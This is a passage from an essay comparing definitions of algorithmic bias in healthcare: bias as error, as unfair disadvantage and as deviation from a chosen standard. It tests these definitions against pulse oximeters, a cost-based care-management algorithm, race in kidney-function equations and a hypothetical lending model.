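Friedman and Nissenbaum would accept this consequence. They chose the Patriot example themselves and did not think the failure was less serious because it wasn't bias. Such a system can still be called inaccurate or unsafe, and a hospital can refuse to use it on those grounds. But a hospital might check for bias, find none and assume that the model is sound, so anyone who adopts the moral definition needs a separate check for accuracy.

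Uniform errors can also have unequal consequences. If the unnecessary drug costs each patient €200 a year, that is 2 per cent of an income of €10,000 but 0.4 per cent of an income of €50,000. Whether the burden is unfair depends partly on who pays for medicines, and comparing predictions with outcomes does not show this. The definition therefore excludes uniform errors only if their effects are also fair.

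### Fairness beyond the absence of bias

Giovanola and Tiribelli think that even if bias is a form of unfairness, a system without bias is not necessarily fair. They say the opposite assumption is common in writing on healthcare algorithms, where researchers equate fairness with non-discrimination, equate non-discrimination with the absence of biases, and then treat fairness as only a matter of distributing care and resources. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* defines AI fairness as the absence of AI bias.

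Their own account begins with why discrimination is wrong. Discrimination denies that someone has the same moral standing as everyone else, which can lead to an unfair distribution and to a society in which people do not regard one another as equals. Fairness therefore has a distributive side and what they call a socio-relational side. For distribution, they adopt two principles from the philosopher John Rawls: morally arbitrary factors should not determine people's opportunities, and the remaining inequalities should not work against the worst off. The right to justification belongs to the socio-relational side. They base this account on respect for people as equals and as individuals with their own commitments and circumstances.

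They give the example of an American health insurer whose algorithm contains no data on race or other sensitive characteristics but does take smoking into account. It treats smokers as people who have chosen to be expensive, so they may pay higher premiums or go to the bottom of the waiting list for subsidised care. The algorithm is unfair even without the sensitive data, because smoking is more common among people who live in harsh conditions and already have trouble getting treatment.

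By Panch and colleagues' definition, the algorithm in this example is biased, because it compounds a socioeconomic inequity. The example therefore does not quite show that fairness requires more than the absence of bias. Giovanola and Tiribelli's argument works here only if bias is defined more narrowly, so that removing sensitive characteristics from the data is enough to eliminate it.

The right to justification illustrates their point better. Suppose a hospital's algorithm decides who can join a treatment programme, never gives reasons, and makes equally few mistakes in every group. No group is at a disadvantage, so the system is unbiased by all three definitions. But a rejected patient cannot find out why or contest the decision, and Giovanola and Tiribelli would call that unfair. According to *A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature*, the European Commission similarly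 divides fairness into two parts. One is a just distribution of benefits and costs, with freedom from "unfair bias", and the other is the ability to contest a decision and seek redress. The Commission's general approach fits Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition better than its wording does, because the phrase "unfair bias" would be redundant if all bias were unfair.

The moral definition is therefore safest if it limits bias to one kind of unfairness, a systematic disadvantage to some people compared with others. An unbiased system may still be unfair in other ways.

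### Ethical problems after mitigation

In *Biases in AI*, Hofmann (2025) defines bias without moral terms, as simplifications or distortions in judgement that systematically affect human decisions. He then names five ethical problems that bias causes: injustice, bad results, loss of autonomy, changes in basic concepts and values, and loss of accountability.

Only the first of these is clearly about unfair disadvantage. Patients lose autonomy, for example, if they consent to a treatment without knowing that the software behind it may be biased. Basic concepts can change if an algorithm built to detect Alzheimer's disease from biological markers comes to define the disease for doctors and patients. Either problem could affect all patients alike. A definition limited to unfairness would leave much of Hofmann's list to other parts of ethics.

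Hofmann expects these problems to persist because nobody can yet remove all bias. He cites a review of models based on electronic health records. Among its studies of bias reduction, 80 per cent reported better performance afterwards, 13.3 per cent reported no change in bias, and 6.7 per cent reported results that depended on the measure. Some biases are also unknown, so nobody can correct them deliberately.

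A more recent example comes from AI that diagnoses cancer from tissue samples. Harvard Medical School reported that the models may learn signals related more to patients' demographics than to disease, and that its researchers had developed a training method, FAIR-Path, to counter this. The method reduced differences in diagnostic performance between demographic groups by about 88 per cent, according to CLP Magazine.

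Whether those 1.2 points still count as bias depends on the moral test. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's definition requires deciding whether "we do not know how to remove it" justifies the gap. Panch and colleagues' definition requires knowing how large the gap was when pathologists worked without the model. Hofmann's definition avoids both questions, because the distortion remains whether or not anyone can justify it.

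Hofmann's usage also allows him to say that some biases are morally good, for instance when one bias counteracts another. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have to describe the same correction as a way of preventing bias, because a good bias is a contradiction in terms under their definition. But Hofmann's usage risks encouraging what he calls "bias numbness", the attitude that bias is inevitable and so nobody needs to care about it. That attitude is harder to maintain if calling a system biased means that it treats someone unfairly.

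## Bias as departure from a chosen standard

Before Hofmann, the philosophers Danks and London had already proposed a more general definition of bias that avoids moral terms. Their 2017 paper, *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, defines bias as deviation from a standard, which leaves open whether a particular bias is bad. The type of standard determines the type of bias. An estimate that departs from the true value in a population is statistically biased, and a judgement that departs from a moral norm is morally biased. Legal, social and psychological biases follow the same pattern.

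Danks and London thought public debate had treated different problems as one. In the dispute over programs that predict reoffending, for instance, they saw several possible statistical, ethical and legal biases, which entered at different points and might need different remedies.

### One system, several standards

Danks and London cite US figures showing that women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Since women are about half of the population, both professions are statistically biased relative to it, engineering by about 42 percentage points towards men and speech pathology by about 47 towards women. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and on how the imbalance came about. Danks and London suspect that the shortage of women in engineering is more likely to reflect discrimination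 than the shortage of men in speech pathology, because employers have a history of discriminating against women. But they think neither figure settles the matter.

Their main technical example is a self-driving car meant for the whole United States but trained only in Pittsburgh, so it learns local driving customs. The car may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to American driving in general. The relevant standard depends on where its makers intend people to use it.

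Meeting one standard can mean departing from another. Danks and London discuss a model that will help allocate healthcare in a population where the present allocation is unjust. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the existing one. Suppose that rural patients are 20 per cent of the people who need a treatment but have received only 10 per cent of it. Training data adjusted to give them 20 per cent would match their share of the need but overstate their share of past treatment by 10 percentage points.

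The law can force a similar choice. If it forbids using a characteristic that helps predict an outcome, a model that uses the characteristic is legally biased, and one that ignores it may be statistically biased. Danks and London say that "unbiased" no longer has a clear meaning in such cases, since no system can meet every standard.

People may also disagree about the moral standard itself. Some think a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash should minimise deaths, whoever the victims are, while others think it may give priority to its passengers. Whichever rule the engineers choose, somebody will consider the car biased.

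### The student-success model

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in a survey for philosophers, add that the deviation must be systematic and may be in an algorithm's output, performance or impact. Their running example is a university that trains a model on past students' records to predict which students will succeed, and uses the predictions to decide whom to admit or support. The model is statistically biased if its predictions differ systematically from the past records, and morally biased if they depend illegitimately on a student's gender.

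Fazelpour and Danks say that the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. Suppose that 60 per cent of students with full-time jobs graduate from the first university, and that the model correctly predicts 60 per cent. A second university, which teaches in the evenings, buys the model. There, 75 per cent of students with full-time jobs graduate, so the prediction is 15 points too low. If the second university uses the model for admissions, it will turn away working applicants who would have done well, and they could reasonably call that unfair.

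The university also has to decide what counts as success. Fazelpour and Danks point out that minority students may face additional difficulties in their first year. If so, using a model that predicts first-year grades rather than second-year grades could deny them places or financial aid. But if the university used the first-year model to decide who gets extra support, the same low predictions could help these students get it.

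Members of a university will want different things from the model. Some care most about how many students stay, and others about helping those who were unlikely to succeed, making up for past injustice, or getting a good return on the money spent. In politics, people with different values can sometimes support the same policy. Fazelpour and Danks argue that this seldom happens with algorithms, because different values almost always require optimising a different quantity in training, which produces a different model.

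### Norms and symmetries

Danks and London do not restrict which standards count, but the philosopher Thomas Kelly does in his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*. According to Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024), Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a *genuine* norm or standard of correctness, so bias in this sense is always bad. For example, an admissions officer who disregards a woman's excellent maths grades departs from the norm of believing what the evidence supports, while one who refuses to consider her out of disrespect for women departs from a moral norm.

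This account helps explain why people argue so much about bias, since they often disagree about which norms are genuine. It also helps explain why they notice bias more readily in others than in themselves. People who check their own behaviour against norms they already accept will usually find that it conforms.

Not every use of the word "bias" is a criticism, however. Antony (2022), another philosopher, gives the example of a coin that someone has bent slightly so that it lands more often with the hollow side up, though nothing is inherently wrong with it. Kelly explains these cases in terms of symmetry. A fair coin is equally likely to land on either side, and a biased coin breaks that symmetry. Typical cases of bad bias also break a symmetry, as when a referee punishes a foul by one team and ignores the same foul by the other.

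Kelly does not think one must always respect symmetry. The traditional counterexample is Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A donkey that always went left would survive, and it would be biased in a harmless sense.

Johnson prefers to define bias by its function, which is to select one conclusion when the evidence fits several equally well, as inductive bias does in machine learning. Johnson thinks the two accounts converge, because the donkey faces such a choice. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias*, a reply to critics, argues that many typical cases of bias do not fit Johnson's description well.

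Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, apply Kelly's idea to AI and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Such a bias may be harmless, so they also give three possible reasons why one might be unacceptable: it makes the system represent something inaccurately, allocates resources unfairly, or departs from a valid rule for processing information.

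In one of Waters and Honenberger's examples, a charity promises to rank requests for emergency food by severity of need and then by distance, but puts some districts at the bottom regardless of need. The charity has broken its own rule and may also have been unfair. In another example, nurses trust a diagnostic machine over doctors more than the evidence justifies. This is a faulty way of reaching a conclusion even when the machine happens to be right. Waters and Honenberger do not apply the three reasons mechanically, because a system with some inaccuracy or unfairness may still be worth using if its benefits are large enough.

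### Biases that improve a system

Adding a bias can be an improvement if bias is defined neutrally. Danks and London describe an autonomous weapon with an added module that stops it from firing near a protected historical site. The module is meant to make the weapon's decisions deviate from those it would otherwise make.

Engineers can also use one bias to cancel another. Suppose women are half of a hospital's patients but only 25 of the 100 people in its training data. Counting each woman's record three times gives the women a total weight of 75, the same as the 75 men. This treats individual records unequally, but the weighted data match the proportion of women among the patients. Danks and London recommend this general strategy when developers cannot fix the data at the source, and they describe the result as an unbiased system with biased components.

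A statistical bias can also make a model more accurate overall by reducing its variance, as with the scale that read 2 kilograms too high but gave steadier readings. Waters and Honenberger caution in a 2024 preprint of their article that the wrong bias can introduce more error than it removes. They add that the benefit is only instrumental, since a model with equally low variance and less bias would generally be better.

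### Error and unfairness as special cases

Most of the definitions in the earlier sections fit the formula "systematic deviation from a standard" once the standard is filled in.

| Definition | Standard | What counts as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Koçak and colleagues | the truth | systematic errors in predictions |
| Moons and colleagues, on risk of bias | a model's true performance | a study's mistaken estimate of that performance |
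| Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei | equal effects, unless a difference is justified | unjustified advantage or disadvantage |
| Panch and colleagues | the existing level of inequity | an increase in inequity |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | reasonable grounds for treating people differently | systematic disadvantage on other grounds |

If a model overestimates every patient's risk of a heart attack by 5 points, a statistician may call it biased and a lawyer may call it unbiased. These judgments need not conflict, even if both people accept the same figures, because the statistician is asking whether the estimates are accurate and the lawyer is asking whether patients are treated equally. The best argument for the neutral definition is that it accommodates both the technical and moral uses of the word and shows which disagreements are only about the choice of standard.

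The neutral definition also includes a standard, which Arias-Duart and colleagues' scheme leaves out. How biased Panch and colleagues' image search for "CEO" appeared depended on the choice of standard. The definition does not replace the scheme, because it specifies neither a source nor the people affected. Danks and London deal with sources separately. Bias can come from the training data, from the information an algorithm uses or leaves out, and from the way it processes that information. It can also come from using the algorithm in the wrong setting or misreading its output. For example, a monitoring system might give each person a score for "surveillance value". The score could mean that the person's identity is uncertain or that the person is probably doing something wrong, and a user who confuses the two will watch the wrong people.

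A full description of the Pittsburgh car would therefore have four parts. The car's data come from one city, it applies that city's customs elsewhere, this endangers people on other roads, and the standard is driving across the whole country.

Those who define bias as unfairness may still object to having their view treated as a special case, because they do not see fairness as just one standard among many. Suppose a bank decides that surnames should affect credit ratings and buys a program that applies this rule perfectly. The program is unbiased relative to the bank's standard. Danks and London can correctly reply that it is biased relative to a moral standard, but their definition does not determine which verdict should matter more.

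Kelly's account works better here, because a prejudiced rule is not a genuine norm. But people have to agree on which norms are genuine before they can apply it, and the neutral definition was attractive partly because it let them put off that argument.

### Whether the definition includes too much

Waters and Honenberger object that, by Danks and London's definition, every crime is a bias because it departs from the standard of legal behaviour. An athlete who fails to make a team would also have given a biased performance. Requiring the deviation to be systematic, as Fazelpour and Danks do, excludes isolated accidents but not the crimes of a burglar who breaks into a house every Friday. Johnson's milder example is a speaker who always mispronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", a systematic deviation that nobody would call bias.

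The symmetry definition handles these cases better. Pronouncing English names carefully while mangling all the foreign ones breaks a symmetry, but mispronouncing one name breaks no obvious one. The definition has trouble with errors that are the same for everyone, such as the 5-point overestimate. The preprint suggests that adding the same amount to every value is still unequal, because it raises small values by a larger proportion. That explanation fails here because every patient's true risk is 18 per cent, so the error raises all of them by the same 28 per cent.

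The published article describes inaccuracy as an asymmetry between a model's answers and reality. But a random mistake also creates such a mismatch, so symmetry doesn't separate bias from other kinds of error. A better standard is that errors above and below the truth should balance, which is roughly the statistician's definition again.

Waters and Honenberger also say that any asymmetry can be described as a bias of some kind. The words "contextually relevant" are then the main limit on what the definition covers, and people can disagree about what is relevant. Waters and Honenberger accept that it is bias for a hospital to give more resources to patients at higher risk, though bias of a desirable kind.

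Defenders of the neutral view can accept that bias is relative to a standard. Speed is relative too. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both speeds are useful to anyone who knows the reference point. Similarly, the word "biased" is informative only to people who know the standard. Danks and London themselves call the bare accusation that an algorithm is biased "uninformative", because it leaves out the size and source of the deviation, the norm in question, and whether the deviation is objectionable.

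This answers the charge that the definition is empty, although the definition is still broader than the ordinary meaning of "bias". Johnson suggests judging general theories of bias by how well they serve a purpose, since no definition is likely to capture every use of the word. By that test, the burglar example matters little, because it would not mislead anyone auditing a hospital's model. A more practical problem is that the definition doesn't help the auditor decide which of countless possible standards to check.

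### Descriptive and normative bias

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer raise a different objection in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (*Bioethics*, November 2025). They distinguish a descriptive sense of "bias" from a normative one. An algorithm is biased in the descriptive sense if its predictions are more accurate for some groups than for others. It is biased in the normative sense if this difference also makes it wrong in at least one respect to use the algorithm on everyone alike. Their descriptive sense is narrower than Danks and London's because it allows only one standard, equal accuracy, but their objection applies to any neutral definition.

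Descriptive bias alone does not imply that anyone should act. The conclusion that a hospital should repair a model or stop using it also requires the premise that this difference in accuracy is objectionable. Danks and London would agree, because their first step in responding to a bias is to decide whether it is a problem.

In discussions of the ethics of algorithms, "biased" has a strong negative connotation, so people may mistake a description for an accusation. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore advise against calling an algorithm biased in the descriptive sense where people ordinarily understand the word morally. This is partly because they think that anyone who publicly alleges bias is making moral demands, which must be justifiable to everyone who reasons well.

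Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, goes further and doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly denies that all neutral uses are misuses, and the word's history in bowls and statistics supports this view. But even if a neutral sense exists, it may not be the one patients or journalists have in mind.

The usual reply is that people who claim bias should name their standard. Danks and London ask for this, and Waters and Honenberger also want them to say whether the deviation is desirable and why. Rather than call a model biased against women, a researcher could say that its sensitivity is 6 points lower for women than for men, that the standard is equal sensitivity, and that the gap is unacceptable because it delays women's treatment. Readers could then dispute the measurement, the standard, or the judgment separately.

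Muralidharan and colleagues consider a similar reply, that people should simply distinguish objectionable biases from the rest. They answer that people do not use the word this way and that confusion would remain a risk. They also worry that if the reform succeeded, "bias" would lose its negative connotation, which might weaken the social norm against discrimination. Hofmann has a similar worry about "bias numbness."

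They argue for the point about confusion without testing how listeners react, but some evidence supports it. Aquino and colleagues tried to clarify the term in their interviews, but participants still understood it differently. Even advocates of the neutral definition find it hard to use consistently. When Danks and London imagine an American self-driving car in Britain, where people drive on the left, they say it would be biased "in the negative sense", words that readers would not need if the neutral meaning came naturally. Fazelpour and Danks adopt the neutral sense but say they will mostly discuss morally problematic cases.

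Naming the standard works well in an audit or a research paper, where readers see the standard next to the result, but less well in a headline or a hurried meeting, where people may repeat only the word "biased". In those settings the word adds little to the 6-point gap except an accusation, so speakers who don't intend one would do better to report only the gap. Researchers still need a general term when they compare different kinds of deviation or explain how one can offset another, and the neutral definition is hard to improve on for that purpose.

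## Whether an accurate system can be biased

The three positions often agree in practice. A system that makes mistakes mostly about one group, and harms that group by making them, is biased by almost any definition. The positions differ when the system's answers are correct, or correct about one thing and wrong about another.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It can work without AI, but like a medical model it infers a hidden quantity from one that is easy to measure. Doctors can check its estimate against an arterial blood sample.

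In 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. They looked for cases in which the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92 to 96 per cent but the blood sample showed less than 88 per cent. At the University of Michigan Hospital, this happened in 88 of the 749 oximeter readings in that range from Black patients (11.7 per cent) and 99 of the 2,778 from white patients (3.6 per cent). In records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans, found a similar gap on general wards.

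These studies used race as a stand-in for skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly with a handheld instrument. They tested five oximeter models on 903 people in English intensive care units. The NHS had supplied these models to COVID patients for home use. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

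A difference of that size can matter a great deal near a threshold. The NHS told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94 per cent or lower. Among patients whose true level was 92 per cent or lower, the oximeters read above 94 per cent in 1.2 to 26.9 per cent of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 per cent for dark skin, depending on the device.

The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy hardly registers this. It combines systematic and random error:

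A_RMS = √(bias² + spread²)

Suppose a pulse oximeter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points and no bias. A patient whose true level is 92 per cent will get a reading above 94 about 16 per cent of the time. If darker skin adds 1.5 points to every reading, that chance rises to about 40 per cent, but the device's root-mean-square error (A_RMS) rises only from 2 to 2.5. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in A_RMS across skin tones. The current international standard for oximeters relies on A_RMS alone, requires observations from only ten people and does not mention skin tone.

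They also found that the devices worked better for people with dark skin in some ways. All five read too low when oxygen levels were high, so the extra point or so on dark skin could make a reading more accurate. Patients with dark skin also had fewer false alarms. The extra point was dangerous when oxygen levels were low, because the oximeters already read too high at those levels.

The cause is at least partly physical. In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a Black patient whose oximeter shows 94 per cent but whose true level may be 91 or lower. Because of such errors, Black patients need follow-up care more often than white patients with the same reading. Alsan, Einav and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician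 behavior when skin tone affects test results*, examined 3.5 million emergency visits by US veterans and found that Black patients received less follow-up care, so clinicians' decisions did not make up for the instrument's error.

How much harm results is less certain. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a sleep study in which scoring based on oximeters found about 20 per cent fewer breathing interruptions in Black participants than in white ones. Such scoring could make Black participants' sleep apnoea look milder than it is. But a systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found the studies of clinical consequences too few and too varied for firm conclusions.

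In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing pulse oximeters on a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review reports that only a quarter of the oximeter clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour. The FDA's 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, would recommend testing on at least 150 people and comparing results across skin tones. Martin and colleagues think its limits may be too loose, because they would allow a difference of 1.5 points between dark and light skin, and the differences they found were no larger than that.

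All three positions can call these oximeters biased. The readings err in a consistent direction, people may miss out on care because of their skin colour, and a blood test provides an obvious standard for comparison. The remaining disagreement is minor. An oximeter can meet the industry's standard for accuracy and still be biased when judged by a more relevant one. Someone who uses Panch and colleagues' definition might also want firmer evidence that the devices make health inequities worse.

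### An algorithm that was right about cost

The best-known case of an accurate but arguably biased algorithm comes from American programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. This care is expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools were then applied to about 200 million people a year.

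They obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims and medical records. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year's claims, which included diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

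The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients were also sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

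Both findings can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. On average, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Lack of insurance does not explain the difference, because all the patients were insured.

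With R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of illnesses, the result is roughly

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

Some invented figures show why the second statement follows from the first. Suppose the health system spends $1,000 on a white patient for each unit of need, but only $800 on a Black patient. A perfect prediction of $4,000 then means 4 units of need for a white patient and 5 for a Black one. More accurate cost predictions would not remove this difference. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

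The error definition requires a comparison with the truth but does not specify which truth, so it can lead to different conclusions about the same scores. The algorithm has little or no racial bias if its scores are compared with next year's cost, but it systematically underestimates how ill Black patients are if they are compared with illness.

An auditor who looked only at a third comparison might have concluded that the algorithm instead favoured Black patients. They made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those automatically identified for the programme.

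### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the choice in two ways. First, they simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The often-quoted second figure comes from this simulation, not from a retrained algorithm. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which an algorithm would not have when making its predictions.

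They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, each to predict a different label. The table shows what the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
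| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group also accounted for less of the total cost and more of the illness. A developer who compared the three models only by overall accuracy would see fairly small differences and could easily miss the large difference in the share of Black patients.

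Family doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With the rest of the software unchanged, a trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

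### Choosing the target and the proxy

Illness is closer than cost to what the programme was for, because the algorithm's stated goal was to identify people with complex health needs. But the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it counts diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor have fewer of them. If Black patients more often went undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the recorded one. The laboratory results partly address this problem, but they exist only for people who had the tests.

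A hospital with limited places presumably wants to help the patients who will benefit most. They are not always the sickest, so even a perfect measure of illness might not identify them. Someone with one badly controlled disease may gain more from a nurse's attention than someone with five stable ones. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, because estimating each patient's benefit is much harder.

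Several steps separate the programme's purpose from the algorithm's label. The hospital wants to provide benefit, uses need as a proxy for benefit, uses recorded illness or cost as a proxy for need, and trains the algorithm to predict that proxy. Testing the algorithm against its label checks only the last step, but the racial gap came from the step before, when the hospital chose a proxy for need.

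The manufacturer had reasons for its choice, since one aim of these programmes is to save money and costs are easy to find in insurance data. If saving money were the only aim, an expensive patient would be a better candidate than an equally sick patient who cost less. Those who define bias as unfair disadvantage would have to decide whether saving money justifies passing over sicker people. Most would probably say no in medical care, partly because discrimination may be why less was spent on those people. But they would be objecting to the programme's aim, which the algorithm could be carrying out without error.

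Under the neutral definition, people must state the standard they are using, so the same system can be "biased relative to illness" and "unbiased relative to cost". That requirement would have been useful in this case, because a developer who had to write down the standard might have noticed that it was cost and asked whether cost meant the same thing for every patient.

### Race in kidney-function equations

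Changing the label reduced the disadvantage to Black patients in the care-management case, but in kidney medicine, a reform meant to make a formula fairer made its errors more unequal.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood that comes mainly from muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests a low GFR. In 2009, a research consortium called CKD-EPI published an equation that also used age, sex and whether the patient was Black. It multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, higher creatinine at the same measured GFR.

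The multiplier could affect treatment. In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20. If the equation gave 18 for a white patient, it gave 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. The Black patient could not start to accumulate waiting time until the disease got worse.

In 2021 the consortium published an equation without race, and a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended it. Critics of the multiplier had argued that race is a social category and a poor indicator of a person's biology, that a single multiplier could not suit a population as varied as Black patients, and that it might delay their care. The task force also wanted an equation that laboratories could adopt immediately and that would not disproportionately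 affect any one group.

The consortium tested the equations on people whose GFR doctors had measured directly. These are the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. A plus sign means the equation made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, leaving out the multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 |
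| 2021, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Simply deleting the multiplier would have put the whole error on Black patients. The 2021 equation is instead a single formula fitted to everyone, so it falls between the two groups and is wrong in a different direction for each. The typical error for Black patients is about as large as before but has the opposite sign, while the error for other patients has grown. The difference between the groups' errors rose from 3.2 to 7.5.

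If bias means a difference in error between groups, the reform made the bias worse. The change was modest for any individual, since at least 85 per cent of each equation's estimates were within 30 per cent of the measured value in both groups.

People who define bias as unfair disadvantage can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion, because the direction of an error matters to the patient. Overestimating GFR may delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list. Underestimating it may bring these forward, but it can also lead a doctor to lower the dose of a drug that the patient needs, or to turn down a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney. People whose GFR the new equation overestimates may now wait longer.

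The reform also shows the difference between the two measurements that Li and colleagues distinguished. The 2021 equation gives the same result for any two people with the same age, sex and creatinine, so race has no direct effect. The 2009 equation came closer to equal accuracy across racial groups. With creatinine alone, the consortium's equations could not fully achieve both equal accuracy and no direct effect of race.

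From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to look for Black candidates whom the old equations had held back and to credit them with the waiting time they had lost. By March 2024, more than 14,000 people had gained an average of about two years. In Europe, where a larger share of patients are white, the main effect of the 2021 equation would be the overestimate, and the European federation for laboratory medicine advised against switching to it.

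A better measurement makes the choice easier. The kidneys also filter out cystatin C, whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. In the consortium's tests, an equation that used both substances but not race was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had a smaller difference between the groups.

### A correct prediction with an unjust history

Each of the cases so far involves an identifiable error. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* begins with a hypothetical bank whose algorithm makes no such error. It approves loans less often for members of an ethnic minority, B, than for the majority, but at the same rate for people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of B do worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work, and they are in fact less likely to repay a given loan. The algorithm's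 decisions widen the wealth gap between the groups.

Suppose that applicants with strong finances repay 95 per cent of the time and those with weak finances 75 per cent, whichever group they belong to. The bank lends only to applicants with strong finances. If 70 of 100 majority applicants have strong finances but only 40 of 100 applicants from group B do, the approval rates are 70 and 40 per cent. To approve 70 applicants from group B, the bank would have to lend to 30 people with weak finances. It would expect 7.5 of them to default, compared with 1.5 among 30 people with strong finances.

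By the error definition, this algorithm is unbiased. Choosing a better target worked in the care-management case because cost was a proxy for something else the hospital cared about. A bank that wants to know who will repay is already predicting repayment itself. The only target that would reveal an error is something like whether the applicant would have repaid in a just society, which is not a fact about the actual loan.

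Those who define bias as unfair disadvantage disagree among themselves. The algorithm seems unbiased by Friedman and Nissenbaum's test, since they accepted a poor repayment record as reasonable grounds for a low credit rating. It would be biased under Panch and colleagues' definition, if that were extended from health to wealth, because it makes an existing inequity worse, which is a version of historical bias.

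Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that contributing to an injustice is always wrong. Their example is the singer Taylor Swift, whose success may owe something to unjust advantages and whose ticket sales may widen unjust inequalities. It seems implausible that selling the tickets is wrong, even if the state ought to tax the profits. A bank might similarly argue that governments should fix schools and housing markets, and that its own job is to lend to people who will repay.

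The comparison is limited because nobody needs a concert ticket to escape poverty, while a loan for a house or business is one of the main ways families build wealth. By refusing people because of the effects of discrimination, the bank helps pass those effects on to their children. Whether that gives the bank a duty, or only the state, depends on how one divides responsibility for past wrongs and on one's theory of just distribution.

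Muralidharan and colleagues' definition is stricter than the ones they criticise. They would call an algorithm biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use is unjust under even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users are failing in their responsibilities. They do not apply this definition to the loan example. But if the predictions are equally accurate for both groups, the algorithm fails the first condition and is not biased, however unjust the history. The same is true of the care-management algorithm if one measures accuracy by cost, so this definition also depends on the choice of target.

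### Which disagreements data could settle

| Case | Bias as error | Bias as unfair disadvantage | Bias as departure from a chosen standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeters | biased | biased | biased relative to blood tests, though some may meet the industry's standard |
| Care-management algorithm | unbiased about cost, biased about illness | biased, unless saving money justifies passing over sicker patients | the same split, with the standard named |
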